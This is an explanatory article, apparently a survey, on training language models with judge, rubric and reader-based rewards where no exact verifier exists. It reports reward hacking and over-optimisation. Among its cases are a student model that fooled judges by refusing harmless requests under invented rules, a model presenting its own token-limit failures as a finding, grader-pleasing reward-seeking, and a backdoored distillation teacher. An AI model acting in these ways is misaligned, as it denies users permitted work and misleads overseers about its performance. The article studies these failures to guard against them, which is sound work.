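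The hardest problem is that graders can mistake fluency for insight, because tone and structure are easy to see while checking the reasoning takes work. Crowd workers made this mistake when they rated student models that imitated ChatGPT, and judge models make it too. A reward that is vague or hard to obtain slows learning, but a student can exploit a reward for fluency by becoming more fluent without becoming more correct.

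### An illustration: 90 per cent accurate and still exploitable

Take an invented example. A student's answers are of three types, and a judge model passes or fails each answer:

| Type of answer | Share at the start | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 90% |
| Empty but persuasive | 0.1% | 99% |
| Plainly bad | 89.9% | 10% |

In each round, the team samples many answers, keeps those that pass, and trains the student until its answers have the same mix of types as the kept answers. Each type's new share is its old share multiplied by its pass rate, rescaled so the shares add up to 100 per cent.

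| Round | Good | Empty | Plainly bad | Answers the judge would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 18% |
| 1 | 49.8% | 0.5% | 49.7% | 50% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 1.6% | under 0.1% | 90% |
| 20 | 93.7% | 6.3% | 0% | 91% |
| 49 | 48.4% | 51.6% | 0% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0% | 99% |

The plainly bad answers disappear early in training, and by round 5 nearly every answer is good. But the ratio of empty answers to good ones grows by a factor of 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1 every round. The ratio starts at 1 to 100, and 1.1 to the power of 49 is just over 100, so empty answers overtake good ones in round 49. The pass rate, the only number the team sees, keeps rising the whole time.

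This problem is hard to see in the judge's average accuracy. The judge is right about 89.9 per cent of the student's first answers, and making it reject every empty answer would raise that only to 90.0 per cent. A cruder judge that passes 70 per cent of good answers and 30 per cent of each of the other two types is right only 70 per cent of the time, but after ten rounds 99.8 per cent of the answers are good, and the share keeps rising. The long-run result depends on whether any bad type passes more often than the good one, however rare that type is at the start. Making the empty type 100 times rarer would only delay the crossover from round 49 to round 97.

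With an exact verifier, the empty type would never overtake. It would fail every time and vanish after the first round.

The example assumes that the types and their pass rates never change, that the student copies the mix of passed answers perfectly, that the team never stops training or replaces the judge, and that samples are large. With only 100 answers per round, there is a 90 per cent chance that the first round contains no empty answers, and the type could disappear by chance. An update based on advantages would change the mix at a different speed, though it also favours answers that score above the mean. The figure of 49 is therefore not a forecast for any real run. In one respect the example understates the judge's weakness, since a real student can produce new kinds of empty answer that pass even more often.

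### Over-optimisation in real training

Reward over-optimisation occurs when the score used in training keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller reward models to predict its scores. When they optimised answers against a smaller model, the large model's score first rose and then fell. Its peak was higher when the smaller model had more parameters or more training data.

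Those experiments used short answers to everyday instructions. Ye and Benton tested longer, more demanding writing. One student wrote 1,000-word stories, and the other wrote plans of the same length for a first experiment on a proposed AI safety project. In the baseline, the judge was the same model as the student and used the same grading instructions as the expert.

| | Short stories | Research plans |
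|---|---|---|
| Student and weak judge | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Stand-in for the human expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Gain in expert's score with the expert's rewards | 39 points | 18 points |
| Share of that gain with the weak judge's rewards | 8% | 39% |

With the weak judge, the expert's score rose at first, then began to fall within a few hundred steps. The turning point varied a good deal between runs, so a team can't pick a safe number of steps in advance. The percentages in the last row also overstate what a team without an expert could expect, because Ye and Benton found the best point by having the expert grade a sample every 50 to 100 steps.

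Rewriting the judge's instructions based on the expert's comments raised the recovered share for stories to about 35 per cent, and further rewrites added little. By then the student's answers had changed, and even with updated instructions the judge agreed with the expert less on the new answers than on the original ones. A measure of a judge's accuracy taken before training can therefore be out of date soon after training begins.

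Agreement with the expert was a useful but incomplete guide to which judges would work. Some judges whose instructions included examples of the expert's grading agreed closely with the expert, yet the student learned to exploit them sooner than judges that used written criteria. As in the invented example, a judge can grade most answers correctly and still have a flaw that the student learns to exploit.

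Retraining the judge on fresh expert grades worked much better. It recovered the full gain with a third of the expert grades for stories and a tenth for research plans, though stories still required tens of thousands. Judges trained only on the expert's scores, without its written reasoning, were much easier to exploit, which is some evidence that a single number leaves out a lot.

The expert was itself a model, Opus, so these results show how closely a student can meet Opus's standards, which may be flawed. Even with the expert's own rewards, training for too long led to mode collapse, in which a model's answers lose their variety, and Ye and Benton had to stop the runs early by hand. A grader that reads one story at a time can't lower a story's score for resembling the others.

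### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Before using a model as a judge, a team needs to know how well it can tell good reasoning from bad. The LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) dataset tests this with 1,461 arguments and 2,140 expert ratings of them. Each argument responds to one of 560 texts that take a position. Cooper and colleagues built the dataset at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in collaboration with Anthropic.

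The experts rate arguments because the conclusions are often disputed. Philosophers disagree about which decision theory is right, so no answer key could list the correct one. They can still agree that a particular objection misses the point. Suppose the position is that pressure on teachers explains why the worst schools improved. One objection is that the same schools also tended to score better the year before they ranked worst, and another is that some head teachers never look at the rankings. Both may be true, but the first seriously weakens the position and the second barely weakens it. A reader can see this without knowing how much of the improvement in a real case came from luck.

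Emery Cooper, one of the researchers, rated nearly all the arguments, and colleagues independently rated some of them. They used seven scales, including how correct an argument is, how strong it is, and how central its target is to the position. For about 50 arguments, four to six people gave separate ratings and then discussed them for seven to eight hours, which is a lot of expert time for a set smaller than a single training batch.

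A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A model that gave every argument half the experts' rating would still score 100. In practice, noise in the experts' ratings limits scores to about 85.

LMCA makes up most of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues introduced in August 2026:

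| Test | What the model does | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences that should be logically consistent | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions on decision theory | 20% | about 100 |

The weighted average of the three ceilings is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

ACCoRD deals with the lack of an answer key differently, by checking whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. For example, one copy of a model might estimate the probability that a claim is true, and another copy the probability that this claim and a second one are both true. The second estimate should never be higher than the first. A program can check this without an answer key, but a model whose beliefs were all consistent and all wrong would score 100. Models wrote nearly 14,000 of these checks,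 and the index uses the 567 that the researchers approved by hand.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index as of 10 August 2026, at 73.6 with a margin of error of 2.1, which was about 17 points below the ceiling. Claude Fable 5, which led Anthropic's models on many other benchmarks, scored lower even though it answered 98 per cent of the decision theory questions correctly. Most of the room for improvement is therefore in rating arguments and staying consistent. These scores predate models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

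### Scores that rise without a key

Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, so the lack of answer keys has not prevented progress. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect the best models to start approaching LMCA's ceiling around August 2027.

The index doesn't show why models reason better about philosophy. The cause may be practice on maths and code, training on more or better text, or judge models that already reward this kind of writing inside the labs. Whichever it is, models can improve at conceptual reasoning without an exact verifier for it. Better scores should also make the reward problem easier, because a model that rates arguments well is a better candidate for a judge. Cooper and colleagues already use models as judges to test how well other models argue. They give the judge a position, the detailed rating instructions, and three arguments against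 the position with their expert ratings, then ask it to rate a new, model-written argument. They report that the judge's ratings are fairly accurate.

That is encouraging for testing, where a model writes an argument once and nobody trains it on the result. A judge used in training has to be more reliable, because the student keeps moving towards whatever scores well. An LMCA score is also an average over many arguments, so a judge could do well on it and still have a rare blind spot like the one in the invented example.

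Epoch AI found a more common kind of bias when it gave models its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes tasks such as planning a research project and designing a graphic, graded by the standards Epoch applies to employees. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities, which a reader who saw only the write-up might well have believed.

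In the November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that six recent models preferred their own output to better human work. The models also tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. None met the employee standard on any task drawn from Epoch's work. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 per cent, 17 points less than Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

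Such a judge would choose a worse answer over better human work, and a student trained on its choices would learn to avoid what made the human work better. The risk is greatest when the judge and the student are the same model, as in Ye and Benton's baseline.

Epoch's findings are consistent with the rising index scores, because a model can agree with experts more and more on average and still favour its own writing. Epoch's tasks include designing charts and running experiments, and the work is judged by one organisation's standard, so the size of the bias could differ for short explanations. But the index mostly measures how models rate arguments that have already been written, and it doesn't show whether they can recognise that somebody else's explanation is better than their own.

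### Why safety researchers want this ability

Many questions about the risks of advanced AI can't be settled by experiment in time to be useful. Examples include how to govern systems more capable than any that exist and how AI systems might fail to cooperate with one another. Cooper and colleagues hope models will help answer these questions. They think much depends on whether models become useful for this work before gaining the most dangerous abilities, so they want to improve conceptual reasoning ahead of other skills.

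Training with verifiers, by contrast, mostly improves skills that a program can check. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, has seen signs of this imbalance. In its June evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise (METR, 2026). In November, METR called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". METR has also added LMCA to its testing, and used it in September for Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

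In Ye and Benton's research-plan task, a small version of the work that safety researchers want to hand over, plans scored by a weak judge eventually got worse while their scores went up. If the same thing happened to a model that assesses safety arguments, the harm could go beyond slow progress, because the model could become better at writing reassuring arguments. People may rely on a bad argument that a system is safe before anyone notices the flaw, whereas bad code often fails when run.

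## Building a substitute reward: judges, rubrics and tests on a reader

Reinforcement learning on the schools question needs a score for every answer, but no program can compute an exact one. Teams have tried breaking the grading into a checklist, training judge models to grade more carefully, and measuring whether an explanation helps its reader. Training on such scores often improves a student, but with enough training the student can also learn to exploit them.

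### A checklist for each prompt

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer, usually with a weight for each one. Schools and universities used rubrics long before AI developers did. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of rubrics with language models and defines them as criteria that are explicit, organised, independent of one another and possible to check separately.

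Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model on questions about medicine and science:

1. A strong model reads a prompt and a reference answer, then writes a rubric for that prompt, with seven or eight criteria on average.
2. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a mistake to avoid.
3. The student, Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 answers to the prompt.
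4. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, grades each answer with the help of the rubric.

In one version, the judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program combines the results:

reward = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ

Here *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *w*ⱼ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. An answer meets a pitfall criterion by avoiding the mistake it describes. Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. If the rubric for the bookshelf question had a single criterion, that the final answer is 120, the formula would give the same reward as RLVR.

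Suppose a student gives three answers to the schools question. One is the sound explanation by luck and selection, one is the story about pressure on heads and teachers, and the third has all the right terms:

> This is regression to the mean. Test scores contain random noise, such as illness on the day, so the lowest-scoring schools tend to be ones that also had bad luck. Their next scores will tend to be closer to average even if the schools haven't changed.

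Nothing in it is false, but it never explains how noise and selection together make the scores rise. An invented rubric might grade the three answers like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Luck answer | Pressure answer | Terms-only answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes the rise to chance | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains that the lowest scorers tend to have had worse luck than average | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
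| Explains that their luck the next year is average on the whole | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives an example of luck affecting a score | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids crediting extra effort | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **1.00** | **0.00** | **0.56** |

The terms-only answer earns 2.2 of the 3.9 available points. A lenient judge might accept "selection matters" as meeting the second criterion, which would raise the reward to 0.82.

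If five of a student's eight rollouts give the pressure story and three are terms-only answers, the average reward is 0.21 and each terms-only answer gets an advantage of +0.35, so the student moves away from the wrong cause. But once all eight rollouts are terms-only answers with the same score, every advantage is zero, and the student learns nothing more until a rollout happens to connect the ideas.

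Independent rubric criteria are easy to check but work poorly for explanations, because a good explanation depends on how its points fit together. A rubric can include a criterion for how the points connect, but the judge then has to decide whether the text makes that connection, which is the hard part of grading the whole answer.

### What the reference answer contributes

On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, models trained with rubrics scored up to 31 per cent higher in relative terms than models trained on the judge's direct scores from 1 to 10. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, the relative gain was up to 7 per cent. Both gains come from a version in which the judge sees the whole rubric but gives a single overall score. Gunjal and colleagues found the weighted sum easier to interpret but more brittle.

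GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the HealthBench results, so part of the larger gain may come from the student learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The GPQA gain is harder to explain this way, because GPQA's multiple-choice questions have an answer key.

A smaller experiment shows where the benefit comes from. The student trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and took a test on 1,000 others.

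| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's direct score | 23.9 |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7 |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Showing the judge a reference answer accounts for 7.8 points of the 12-point gap between direct scores and the best rubric. Much of the reward's value therefore comes from someone having already written a good answer. Olmo 3's chat judge also receives reference answers for some prompts. Training directly on the expert answers gave the lowest score. That comparison probably favors rubrics, because HealthBench also grades with rubrics, but it suggests that the same expert knowledge can be more useful as a grading standard than as text to copy.

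The exact weights mattered little. The student scored 38.8 without the importance labels and 37.2 with the full rubric, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. The full-rubric setup appears to be the same one that scored 35.9 in the previous comparison, so gaps of a point or two may be chance. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls didn't help because models are poor at predicting which mistakes a student will make. In the schools question, the pitfall about extra effort is perhaps the most useful criterion, but only someone who knows the misconception would think to include it.

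Rubrics seem to offer less when an answer is simply right or wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) had a judge read a maths solution and answer only "yes" or "no", and used the probability of "yes" as the reward. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, this method scored 88.0 out of 100 for agreement with the answer key on school maths problems. A rubric method scored 74.5.

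### Changing the criteria during training

A student can learn to exploit a fixed rubric. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used a fixed rubric to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short stories. The model's reward rose steadily, but its stories didn't consistently improve in comparisons with the original model's. When the group trained models on one criterion each, such as plot coherence, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell.

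Their method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight, and the older ones split the other half equally. The judge compares answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time, and an answer's reward on each criterion is the share of the other answers that it beats. The judge is a frozen copy of the student from before training, so the method needs no stronger model.

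| Training | Stories: wins against the original model | Health advice: gain on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, separate scores | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Fixed rubric, pairs | 69.6% | not reported |
| Changing rubric, separate scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Changing rubric, pairs | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Comparing pairs of answers helped most with stories, while changing the rubric helped most with health advice. Motwani and colleagues' explanation is that a judge can reliably score a criterion such as "lists all side effects" by reading one answer, but "has a clear plot" is easier to judge by comparing two. By that reasoning, comparing pairs would help with the schools question, because "explains the connection" is a matter of degree.

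Three professional annotators also compared 500 pairs of stories each and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5 per cent of the time. This is stronger evidence than a model's judgement, but it doesn't compare the method with a fixed rubric, and liking a story is different from checking an argument. A judge model's pairwise choices can also disagree with its rubric scores. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the trained model's stories in 59.2 per cent of pairs but gave them a slightly lower average rubric score than the original model's, 40.0 against 40.8.

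### Writing the criteria after reading the answers

Whoever writes a rubric in advance has to guess how answers will differ. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, have the judge read two answers first, list the important differences and turn those into criteria. General written principles guide its choice of criteria and weights. The judge then scores the first answer against the second on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better), and a program takes the weighted average:

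*s* = Σₖ *w*ₖ*v*ₖ / Σₖ *w*ₖ

The clearest difference between the luck answer and the terms-only answer is that only the luck answer explains why the lowest scorers were unlucky. Suppose the judge gives this criterion a weight of 3 and a score of +2, and brevity a weight of 1 and a score of −1. The luck answer then wins by (3 × 2 − 1 × 1) / 4 = 1.25. To save computing time during training, the judge compares each rollout with one other, chosen at random from the same group.

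Reading the answers before writing its criteria made the judge more accurate. It scored 90.7 on RewardBench 2, a test of how well graders pick the better answer, compared with 86.2 when it wrote the criteria from the prompt alone.

The benefit for the student was smaller. The student averaged 71.3 across five benchmarks when it trained on these comparisons, 69.4 when the judge graded answers separately under the same principles, and 68.4 with an ordinary reward model. More than two thirds of the 2.9-point gain over the reward model came from JudgeMark, which tests how well a model grades writing. The score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, fell by a point. None of the five benchmarks grades explanations.

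### Leaving the checkable parts to a program

Some answers combine facts that a program can check with reasoning that it can't. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model on questions about images and split each rubric accordingly. For a checkable criterion, such as the time on a clock, one model extracts the value from the answer without seeing the correct value, and a program compares the two. A judge model grades the remaining criteria. Across 15 benchmarks, the average score was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with RLVR, depending on the training data.

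The program hardly affected the grader's accuracy on ordinary answers, which was 95.0 per cent with it and 95.3 per cent without it. But it made the grader harder to trick. Answers designed to fool the grader wrongly received credit 18.0 per cent of the time with the program and 21.2 per cent without it. A team that measured only accuracy on ordinary answers would have seen no reason to include the program.

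Yu and colleagues also set the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, so that meeting minor criteria can't make up for the failure. The terms-only answer fails one, so its reward would drop from 0.56 to 0. It would still get 0.82 from the lenient judge, because the rule only applies to failures that the judge detects.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge can also write out its reasoning before it gives a score. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student on 3,000 maths problems whose answers are hard for a program to compare. The graders in the table saw no reference answers during training. The scores are averages over five maths competitions.

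| Source of the reward | Student's score |
|---|---|
| None (the student before training) | 35.2 |
| Best reward model without reasoning | 36.1 |
| The student's own original model as judge | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B as judge | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B after training as a judge | 43.4 |

To train the judge, the group sampled 16 answers per problem from the student and used GPT-OSS-120B to mark each one right or wrong. They then trained Qwen3-32B, the judge, to grade the same answers, rewarding it whenever its verdict matched GPT-OSS-120B's. Its training data included the student's own mistakes, and it gave better rewards than judges trained on another model's answers.

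The trained judge's lead over the untrained one is only 1.5 points, and on one of the five competitions the student did worse with the trained judge. The group also trained the judge only once, on answers from before the student's training, so it could become outdated as the student changes.

The judge also has to be good enough to benefit from the training. When the group trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge its own answers, the student scored 37.8, slightly lower than with the same judge before training.

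Small differences between judges can have large effects on training. In a separate experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues had models decide whether a student's answer was equivalent to a reference answer. On difficult cases, a small specialised model agreed with people 82.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B 95.2 per cent. Training with the small model's verdicts lowered a student's average score from 13.3 to 9.5, while training with GPT-OSS-120B's raised it to 31.8.

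The group tested the students that learned from its trained judges only on maths and physics, where reference answers can confirm an improvement. For ordinary chat, it tested only an untrained judge, the model the student started from. Learning from that judge raised the student's AlpacaEval score from 37.5 to 43.9, slightly above the 43.0 it reached with the best reward model.

### A judge trained on expert ratings

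Conceptual arguments have no answer key, so the judge's training labels must come from people who can rate the arguments. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes fine-tuning Qwen 3.6-27B on the expert ratings in LMCA, a dataset of arguments about philosophy and AI risk.

Unlike the maths judges, this model doesn't write out any reasoning. It reads a position and an argument against it, then predicts a single digit from 0 to 9. The rating is the average of the digits, weighted by their probabilities:

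rating = Σ *d* × *p*(*d*), for *d* from 0 to 9

If the model gives 7 and 8 each a probability of one half, the rating is 7.5. This requires no sampling, so the same argument always gets the same rating. The method also lets the team train on expert scores alone, which are much easier to collect than written reasoning. Before training, Qwen was almost as accurate this way as when it reasoned first, although Claude Opus 4.8 lost more accuracy without reasoning.

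The team trained the model to match a bell curve around the expert's rating, so that the penalty grows with the size of the error. If they had trained it to match only the average, the model could have reproduced an expert rating of 5 by splitting its probability between 1 and 9.

The team repeated the training on five different divisions of the data. In every case, the judge improved on arguments it hadn't seen, and on average it closed about half the gap between the original model and Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement was on bad arguments. These are the results from one division, for arguments that the expert had rated at 0.1 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1:

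| Author of the weak argument | Number | Rated 0.9 or higher before training | Rated 0.9 or higher after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 58 | 29% | 0% |
| A person | 42 | 10% | 0% |

The judge might have learned only to mark down text that sounds model-written. To test this, the team had it rate reworded and Mandarin versions of the arguments. It kept its advantage on the reworded versions, so it hadn't just memorised particular phrases. The Mandarin results were mixed, and in two of the five divisions the trained judge did worse than the original.

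Longer training seems to help with that. On one division, the team went from three passes through the data to twelve, with fewer arguments (262 instead of 343). The figures below are a weighted measure of how often the judge ranks two arguments in the wrong order, so lower is better.

| Training | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| 3 passes | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| 12 passes | 0.053 | 0.055 |

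A judge that improves this much in both languages is probably responding to more than style. It could still be relying on a shortcut, though, because features such as how confident an argument sounds can remain after rewording and translation.

These results are good, but they come from a few hundred existing rated arguments. No student has yet trained against this judge, and the team expects reward hacking to be a major problem. Even 0 failures out of 58 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 5 per cent, which a student might be able to exploit.

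### Testing an explanation on a reader

A team can measure what a reader can do after reading an explanation, instead of grading the explanation itself. In 2024, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried a version of this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a small model to check solutions to school maths problems. They rewarded a larger model, the "helpful" prover, for correct solutions that convinced the checker, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. As training went on, people with limited time checked the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately.

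A year later, Cetin, Zhao and Tang of Sakana AI used the reader's success as the reward in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*. A teacher model receives a problem with its solution and writes an explanation connecting the two. A student model reads the explanation, and the teacher's reward rises with the probability that the student then assigns to the correct solution.

By itself, this would reward an explanation of the bookshelf question that consisted only of "the answer is 120". The method therefore adds a penalty, based on KL divergence, for reasoning to which the student would assign low probability without having seen the solution. This addresses the main weakness of ordinary answer-conditioned traces. Students trained on explanations from a 7-billion-parameter teacher did better than students trained on processed traces from far larger models.

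For the schools question, the reader could answer the follow-up question that exposes the gambler's fallacy: *After an unlucky year, is a school more likely than not to beat its own long-run average?* The correct answer is no. The reward could be the change in the log probability that the reader gives to "no". In this invented example, the reader starts at 50 per cent:

| Explanation | Probability of "no" afterwards | Reward |
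|---|---|---|
| Luck and selection | 80% | +0.47 |
| Terms only | 50% | 0 |
| The school is "due some luck" | 20% | −0.92 |

The test can separate answers that a rubric might score the same. The answer that only names terms gets no reward because it doesn't help the reader, and the answer that commits the gambler's fallacy gets a penalty even though it mentions regression to the mean.

If the reader already gives the correct answer, "no", a probability of 99 per cent, an explanation can barely improve its prediction, while a very weak reader may not understand a good explanation. An explanation can also score well by including the answers to likely follow-up questions without making the subject any clearer. And if the reader is a model, training may favour wording that helps that model but not a person.

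Persuasion becomes a problem when there is no known answer to test the reader on. For a disputed question in philosophy, a team could measure only whether the reader comes to agree, and a confident bad argument might persuade the reader as well as a good one. Models can learn to write convincing wrong solutions, as the sneaky prover did, and the researchers could identify those solutions only because they had an answer key.

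### Students that learn to fool the judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested how reliable judges remain under long training. They treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen judges to reproduce them. They then trained student models on the Qwen judges' scores and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results.

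Students trained with judges that scored answers immediately ended up with almost perfect rewards, but GPT-OSS-120B rated their answers lower and lower. When the judges reasoned before scoring, GPT-OSS-120B's ratings rose along with the rewards, and did so sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

When the researchers read the answers behind this apparent success, they found that a Llama student with 8 billion parameters was refusing harmless requests, citing invented rules against them and adding text that praised the refusal. The student had learned to deceive the small judge, and the same tactic worked on GPT-OSS-120B and on GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On that benchmark, the student scored 89.6 per cent in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2.

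Liu and colleagues tried several remedies:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger judges without reasoning | Students reached a higher peak, and the decline came later |
| A KL penalty for moving away from the original student | Didn't prevent the decline |
| Rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B, for a judge without reasoning | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B rose from 87.8 to 89.7, but students still exploited the judge |
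| Judges that learned to reason without copying GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning | Students exploited them in much the same way as judges without reasoning |
| Longer reasoning by the judge | Higher ratings from GPT-OSS-120B |
| Comparing pairs of answers | The student trained with a reasoning judge still learned to deceive |
| Warnings about the trick in GPT-OSS-120B's own instructions | It still failed to detect the trick |

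Liu and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about the conceptual reasoning judge, which, like the judges that failed in their study, scores without reasoning first. Those judges had agreed closely with GPT-OSS-120B before the students' training began, so the conceptual reasoning judge's accuracy on existing arguments doesn't guarantee that it would be reliable as a training reward.

Updating the reward during training has worked better than strengthening a fixed judge. Ye and Benton recovered the full gain from expert rewards by retraining the judge on fresh expert grades. Motwani and colleagues' student models kept improving for more than 1,000 steps as new criteria were added, and human readers confirmed that the stories were better. But neither experiment tested whether explanations became more correct, and retraining the judge on fresh grades requires an expert throughout training.

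Training may also change what a student aims for. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions sided with the grader more often. If this happens more widely, replacing a flawed judge may not be enough, because the student could look for ways to please the new one.

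A team can still catch a trick like the Llama student's by reading its answers. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 of them by hand and found the same strategy throughout. It would take a reader who knows the subject to catch a subtler failure, such as thousands of fluent terms-only explanations.

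## Distilling explanations that nobody can check against an answer

Distillation needs only a model that can write a good explanation, whereas rubrics, judge models and tests on a reader all need some way of recognising one. If a teacher model explains regression to the mean well, a student model can learn from its text or its token probabilities without anyone defining what makes the explanation good. But if the teacher is wrong, nothing in the training corrects the error.

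### Sixteen explanations with the same mistake

With a stronger teacher, a team could handle the schools question, and thousands of prompts like it, in four steps:

1. The teacher writes 16 explanations for each prompt.
2. A model groups them by the cause they give, and the team keeps one explanation from the largest group.
3. An expert reads a sample of the explanations that remain.
4. The student trains on the rest.

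The second step removes mistakes that vary from sample to sample. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 prompts, a random 20 per cent of the teacher's explanations for 9,000 prompts are wrong. For the other 1,000, the teacher repeats a popular misconception, giving the same wrong explanation 95 per cent of the time.

| What the team keeps | Share that is wrong |
|---|---|
| Every explanation | 27.5% |
| One from the largest group | about 10% |
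| One from the largest group, if at least 15 of the 16 agree | about 39% |

The vote removes nearly all the random errors but almost none of the misconceptions, and more samples wouldn't change that. Requiring near-unanimity makes the problem worse, because this teacher's answers are more consistent when they reflect a misconception than when they are right.

An expert who reads a sample of 200 explanations would come across only about 20 of the roughly 1,000 errors. A judge model can then search the whole dataset for each misconception the expert finds, such as the claim that an unlucky school is "due some luck". This is easier than deciding whether an explanation is right, but it finds only misconceptions the expert has already seen.

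### "Unhackable" from the teacher's point of view

The team could also use on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own explanations. Thinking Machines call reverse KL "unhackable", unlike most reward models, because a low divergence always means behaviour that is desirable "from the teacher model's point of view". That last phrase is an important limit, since the teacher may be wrong. Suppose the teacher commits the gambler's fallacy in 90 per cent of its explanations of the schools question:

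| Student | Fallacy | Sound explanation | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the teacher | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| Is nearly always right | 1% | 99% | 2.22 |

Training would leave the first student alone and push the second towards the fallacy.

The claim does hold in a narrower sense. A reward model can give its highest scores to text unlike anything in its training data, such as the invented refusals that fooled several judges. A student that matches its teacher exactly can write only what the teacher would write, so its faults are the teacher's faults, some of which may have been planted deliberately. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that used a sabotaged teacher and prompts containing a hidden trigger. The student learned to behave harmfully when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, it got better at refusing harmful requests,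 so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement.

Real students never match their teachers exactly, and they can pick up the wrong things along the way. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, define teacher hacking as a student moving closer to its teacher while moving away from the truth. To measure it, they used a third model, the oracle, as the truth. Their main experiment used small T5 models and a summarisation task:

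1. The oracle, with 3 billion parameters, answered 25,000 prompts.
2. A teacher with 800 million parameters and a student with 250 million both trained on those answers.
3. The teacher answered 200,000 prompts once each.
4. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on this fixed set, going through it 50 times.

On held-out prompts, the student's distance from the teacher kept falling, while its distance from the oracle fell and then rose. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where the student would also get worse at matching the teacher on new prompts.

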